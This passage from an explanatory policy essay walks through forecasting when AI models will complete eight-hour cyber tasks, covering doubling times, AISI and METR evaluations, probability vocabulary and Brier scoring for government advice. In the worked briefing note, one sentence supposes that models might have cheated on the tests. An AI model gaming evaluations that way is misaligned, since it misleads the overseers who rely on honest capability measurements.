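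The argument is strongest for ordinary employment. Suppose models will be able to do a certain job in two years, and employers will then need ten years to reorganise their work around them. If capabilities improve twice as fast, the full effect arrives in 11 years instead of 12. At the September hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution made the related point that the number of jobs affected depends on which departments companies choose to hand over to AI. A labour ministry would learn more from a trend in how employers use AI than from a more precise doubling time.

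The argument that slow adoption delays AI's effects is weaker for misuse. A criminal who downloads a more capable hacking model doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a procurement office, so new capabilities can cause harm within weeks. AI companies can also adopt their own models faster than most employers can. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

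Their own recommendations also depend partly on forecasts. They favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Both can take years, so a government that waits for clear signs of harm may start too late.

Officials need to follow adoption as well as capability. Under the EU code's recitals, developers should already consider extrapolated "adoption rates" when they identify risks. But each developer mainly sees how people use its own models, so a government that wants to track adoption across the whole economy will have to collect the data itself.

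## A worked briefing note on when a capability threshold will be crossed

Suppose that in February 2026 a British department starts work on a cyber security rule that will take effect in February 2029. An official there asks an adviser when AI models will be able to complete eight-hour cyber tasks with 80% reliability.

The adviser works inside government and already has the figures that AISI will publish in May. They include a 16-minute time horizon at 80% success for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, and a doubling time of 4.7 months, which replaced November's estimate of eight months.

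### The first draft

Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or 4.9 doublings. Multiplying 4.9 by the doubling time and counting from the end of September 2025 gives the dates below. The doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months are the shortest and longest that AISI got when it refitted the trend leaving out one model at a time.

| Doubling time | Months to reach eight hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
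| 4.1 months | 20 | June 2027 |
| 4.7 months | 23 | End of August 2027 |
| 5.0 months | 25 | October 2027 |
| 8 months | 39 | January 2029 |

The adviser trusts the newer rate and writes, "AI will be able to carry out day-long cyberattacks by August 2027."

### What happened

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, under the usual token limit. The forecast was about 17 months too late using the newer rate and almost three years too late using the older one.

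Some of the error came from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best model for cyber tasks. But even if the best model in September 2025 had managed one-hour tasks, three doublings would have remained, and the forecast would have been for December 2026.

The short record was a bigger problem, because about 15 months of data, or roughly three doublings, had to support a forecast of nearly five more. Leaving out one model at a time shows how much the forecast depends on any single existing model, but it can't account for a future model that is far better than all of them. The range it produced, June to October 2027, looked precise but was off by more than a year.

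A different starting year would not have helped. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, those rates would reach the threshold in autumn 2029 and early 2028, respectively.

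Asking experts would not have helped either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked almost the same question about METR's software tasks in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so even at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, a model would have reached eight hours by about September 2027.

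The same people expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The trend predicted the date poorly, but these forecasters would have given the official an even later one.

### Why a perfect score does not give a horizon

If a model never fails on the longest tasks in a test, its horizon could be almost any length above them. On the simplest version of METR's curve (β = 1), a model that passes 95% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of 57 hours, and one that passes 99% has an 80% horizon of 297 hours. If success falls more steeply with task length (β = 2), the same two scores give 26 and 60 hours. To rule out a success rate of 95% or less with the usual statistical confidence, a model would have to pass 59 different tasks without failing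 one, and AISI had six.

Perfect results on six tasks don't prove that the model has reached 80%. Repeated attempts at a task mostly give the same result, so the sample is effectively six. A model that can do 80% of all such tasks has a 26% chance of being able to do all six (0.8^6). AISI would need to see the model pass 14 out of 14 long tasks to be reasonably sure that its true rate was above 80%.

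The task lengths are uncertain too. METR (2026) found that about 80% of its estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true value, and that most of its longest tasks were probably shorter than their labels. If AISI's estimates for its six long tasks are about as noisy, an "eight-hour" task might take only two hours. That is a difference of two doublings, or about nine months at AISI's rate.

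METR sensibly reported a result at the edge of its measurement range as a minimum. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

Whether models have crossed the eight-hour threshold at all also depends on the definition. Despite the perfect score, AISI's fitted estimate in July of the best 80% horizon under the same token limit was only about two hours. So models crossed the threshold in spring 2026 if it means their success rate on AISI's eight-hour tasks, but were still two doublings short if it means the fitted horizon. The adviser has to choose a definition before making the forecast. The success rate seems better here, because it directly measures what the official asked about and doesn't depend on the shape of a curve.

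The adviser also has to say how many tokens and attempts the model gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a technical paper behind AISI's July study, models had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens and could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent try has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so "80% reliability" could describe a model that usually fails on its first try.

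### Words for probability

The adviser's draft also gave no probability, and adding a word like "likely" would not have helped much. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how, in 1951, Kent and other US intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department's planners thought the phrase meant much less. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

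Kent's solution was to tie a few words to numbers. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), now requires US intelligence analysts to use a scale of this kind. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale, explained in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The two scales use many of the same words for different probabilities.

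| Chance | US intelligence term | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 40% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Very likely |

British officials may know a third scale, the "probability yardstick" that the NCSC used in its forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027. Someone who advises several governments should therefore give the probability as a number, with or without a term such as "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a numerical range when there is enough information for one.

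Both standards separate how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. ODNI doesn't let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers may confuse the two. An adviser can think an event 80% likely and still have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on six tasks.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief objects that analysts rarely use the ODNI scale because they find it restrictive and cumbersome, and that customers often need to know only that something is likely. Saying only "likely" is reasonable on a phone call, but a department may use a written note for months, and a later reader can't ask the adviser what the word meant.

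### The note rewritten

Here are three versions of the key sentence.

| Version | Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | AI will be able to carry out day-long cyberattacks by August 2027. | It turns test tasks into attacks and an extrapolation into a certainty, and leaves out the success rate. |
| Better | If the trend since late 2024 continues, AI models will complete eight-hour cyber tasks with 80% success by about August 2027. | The official can't tell how likely the trend is to continue or how far off the date could be. |
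| Good | There is about an 80% chance that, before the rule takes effect in February 2029, an AI model will succeed in at least 80% of its attempts at AISI's cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. | The official still needs the test conditions, the range of dates and the evidence, which follow in the note. |

The official learns from the good sentence whether models will probably reach the threshold before the rule takes effect. That matters more to the department than the exact month, and it is much easier to predict correctly.

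The 80% is a judgement, but the adviser can show how they reached it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest judging a condition separately from what follows from it. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance that task length will keep doubling at least every eight months. If it does, the adviser gives a 95% chance that models will cross the threshold in time. If growth is slower, the adviser puts that chance at 20%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80%.

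For the early end of the range, the adviser can use METR's January 2026 doubling time for software tasks since 2024, which was 2.9 months. From 16 minutes, that rate leads to eight hours in December 2026. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate how wrong their whole picture of a system may be, so the range shouldn't end there without some probability beyond it. The note could read:

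> There is about an 80% chance that, before the rule takes effect in February 2029, an AI model will succeed in at least 80% of its attempts at AISI's cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. There is about a 15% chance of this happening before the end of 2026. The rule should not assume that models can't do this work. The forecast is for self-contained test tasks, with one answer and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Models would probably get there sooner with more tokens. Success on these tasks would not show that a model could break into a well-defended network. Recent growth rates lead to dates between December 2026 and January 2029. The early date uses METR's rate for software tasks since 2024, and the late one uses AISI's rate for cyber tasks since early 2023. We have low confidence in these dates, because AISI has only six tasks this long and few human timings for them. A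 new training method or one unusually strong model would bring the date forward. A shortage of computing power, or evidence that models had cheated on the tests, would delay it. We will revise this note on 1 June 2026, or within a week if any model completes three of the six tasks.

This note would have been adequate, but not impressive, in light of Mythos Preview. The main forecast came true, the advice about the rule was right, and the model's results would have triggered a revision before June. But the adviser had thought such an early date unlikely. It is also easy to choose 15% in hindsight, and many advisers looking at the first table would have written 2% or nothing.

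ODNI asks analysts to explain how a judgement differs from the previous one. The revised note might begin, "In February we gave a 15% chance that this would happen in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview has now completed all six tasks on every attempt. The tasks are too few and too short to show how much more it can do."

After that, the official needs to ask a different question, perhaps about defended networks, which AISI had begun to test by December. The adviser should also explain that tests of attack skills don't measure how much AI helps defenders, as RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes. A higher score on these tests therefore doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks.

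### The cost of being wrong

If the date an adviser predicts is too late, the department is unprepared and may stop asking that adviser. If it is too early, officials may ignore the next warning. American intelligence agencies have made both kinds of mistake. They failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in a flawed 2002 estimate they warned of Iraqi weapons that nobody found. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress required analysts to express uncertainty properly after both failures.

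ODNI forbids analysts to distort an assessment to favour a policy. That is a good rule here too, because an adviser may be tempted to choose the date that would be less embarrassing to get wrong, and officials can weigh the costs themselves if they have an honest probability. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £10 million loss if models crossed the threshold in 2026. It is worth paying for at any probability above 10%. The 15% in the note would therefore have justified the precaution, even though the adviser expected a later date, but it would not have justified a ban that cost £8 million to prevent the same loss.

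Frequent revisions can also damage credibility. FutureSearch, which helped produce the *AI 2027* timeline forecast, reports that the other forecasters' median dates for a "superhuman coder" had slipped by January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's to late 2029 and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. It says both published a major update in April, after METR's time horizon began doubling every four months. They gave their reasons each time, but someone who saw only the dates might think they were guessing. Even so, keeping the old dates after the evidence had changed would have been worse.

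An adviser who says only that something is "possible" tells the official nothing useful. That answer is the safest for the adviser's reputation because no outcome can disprove it, but ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

A department can discourage this by keeping every forecast and scoring it. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the success-rate definition, the rewritten note scores 0.04 for its 2029 forecast and 0.72 for its 2026 forecast. The first draft implied no chance of a crossing in 2026, so it would have scored 1, the worst possible score.
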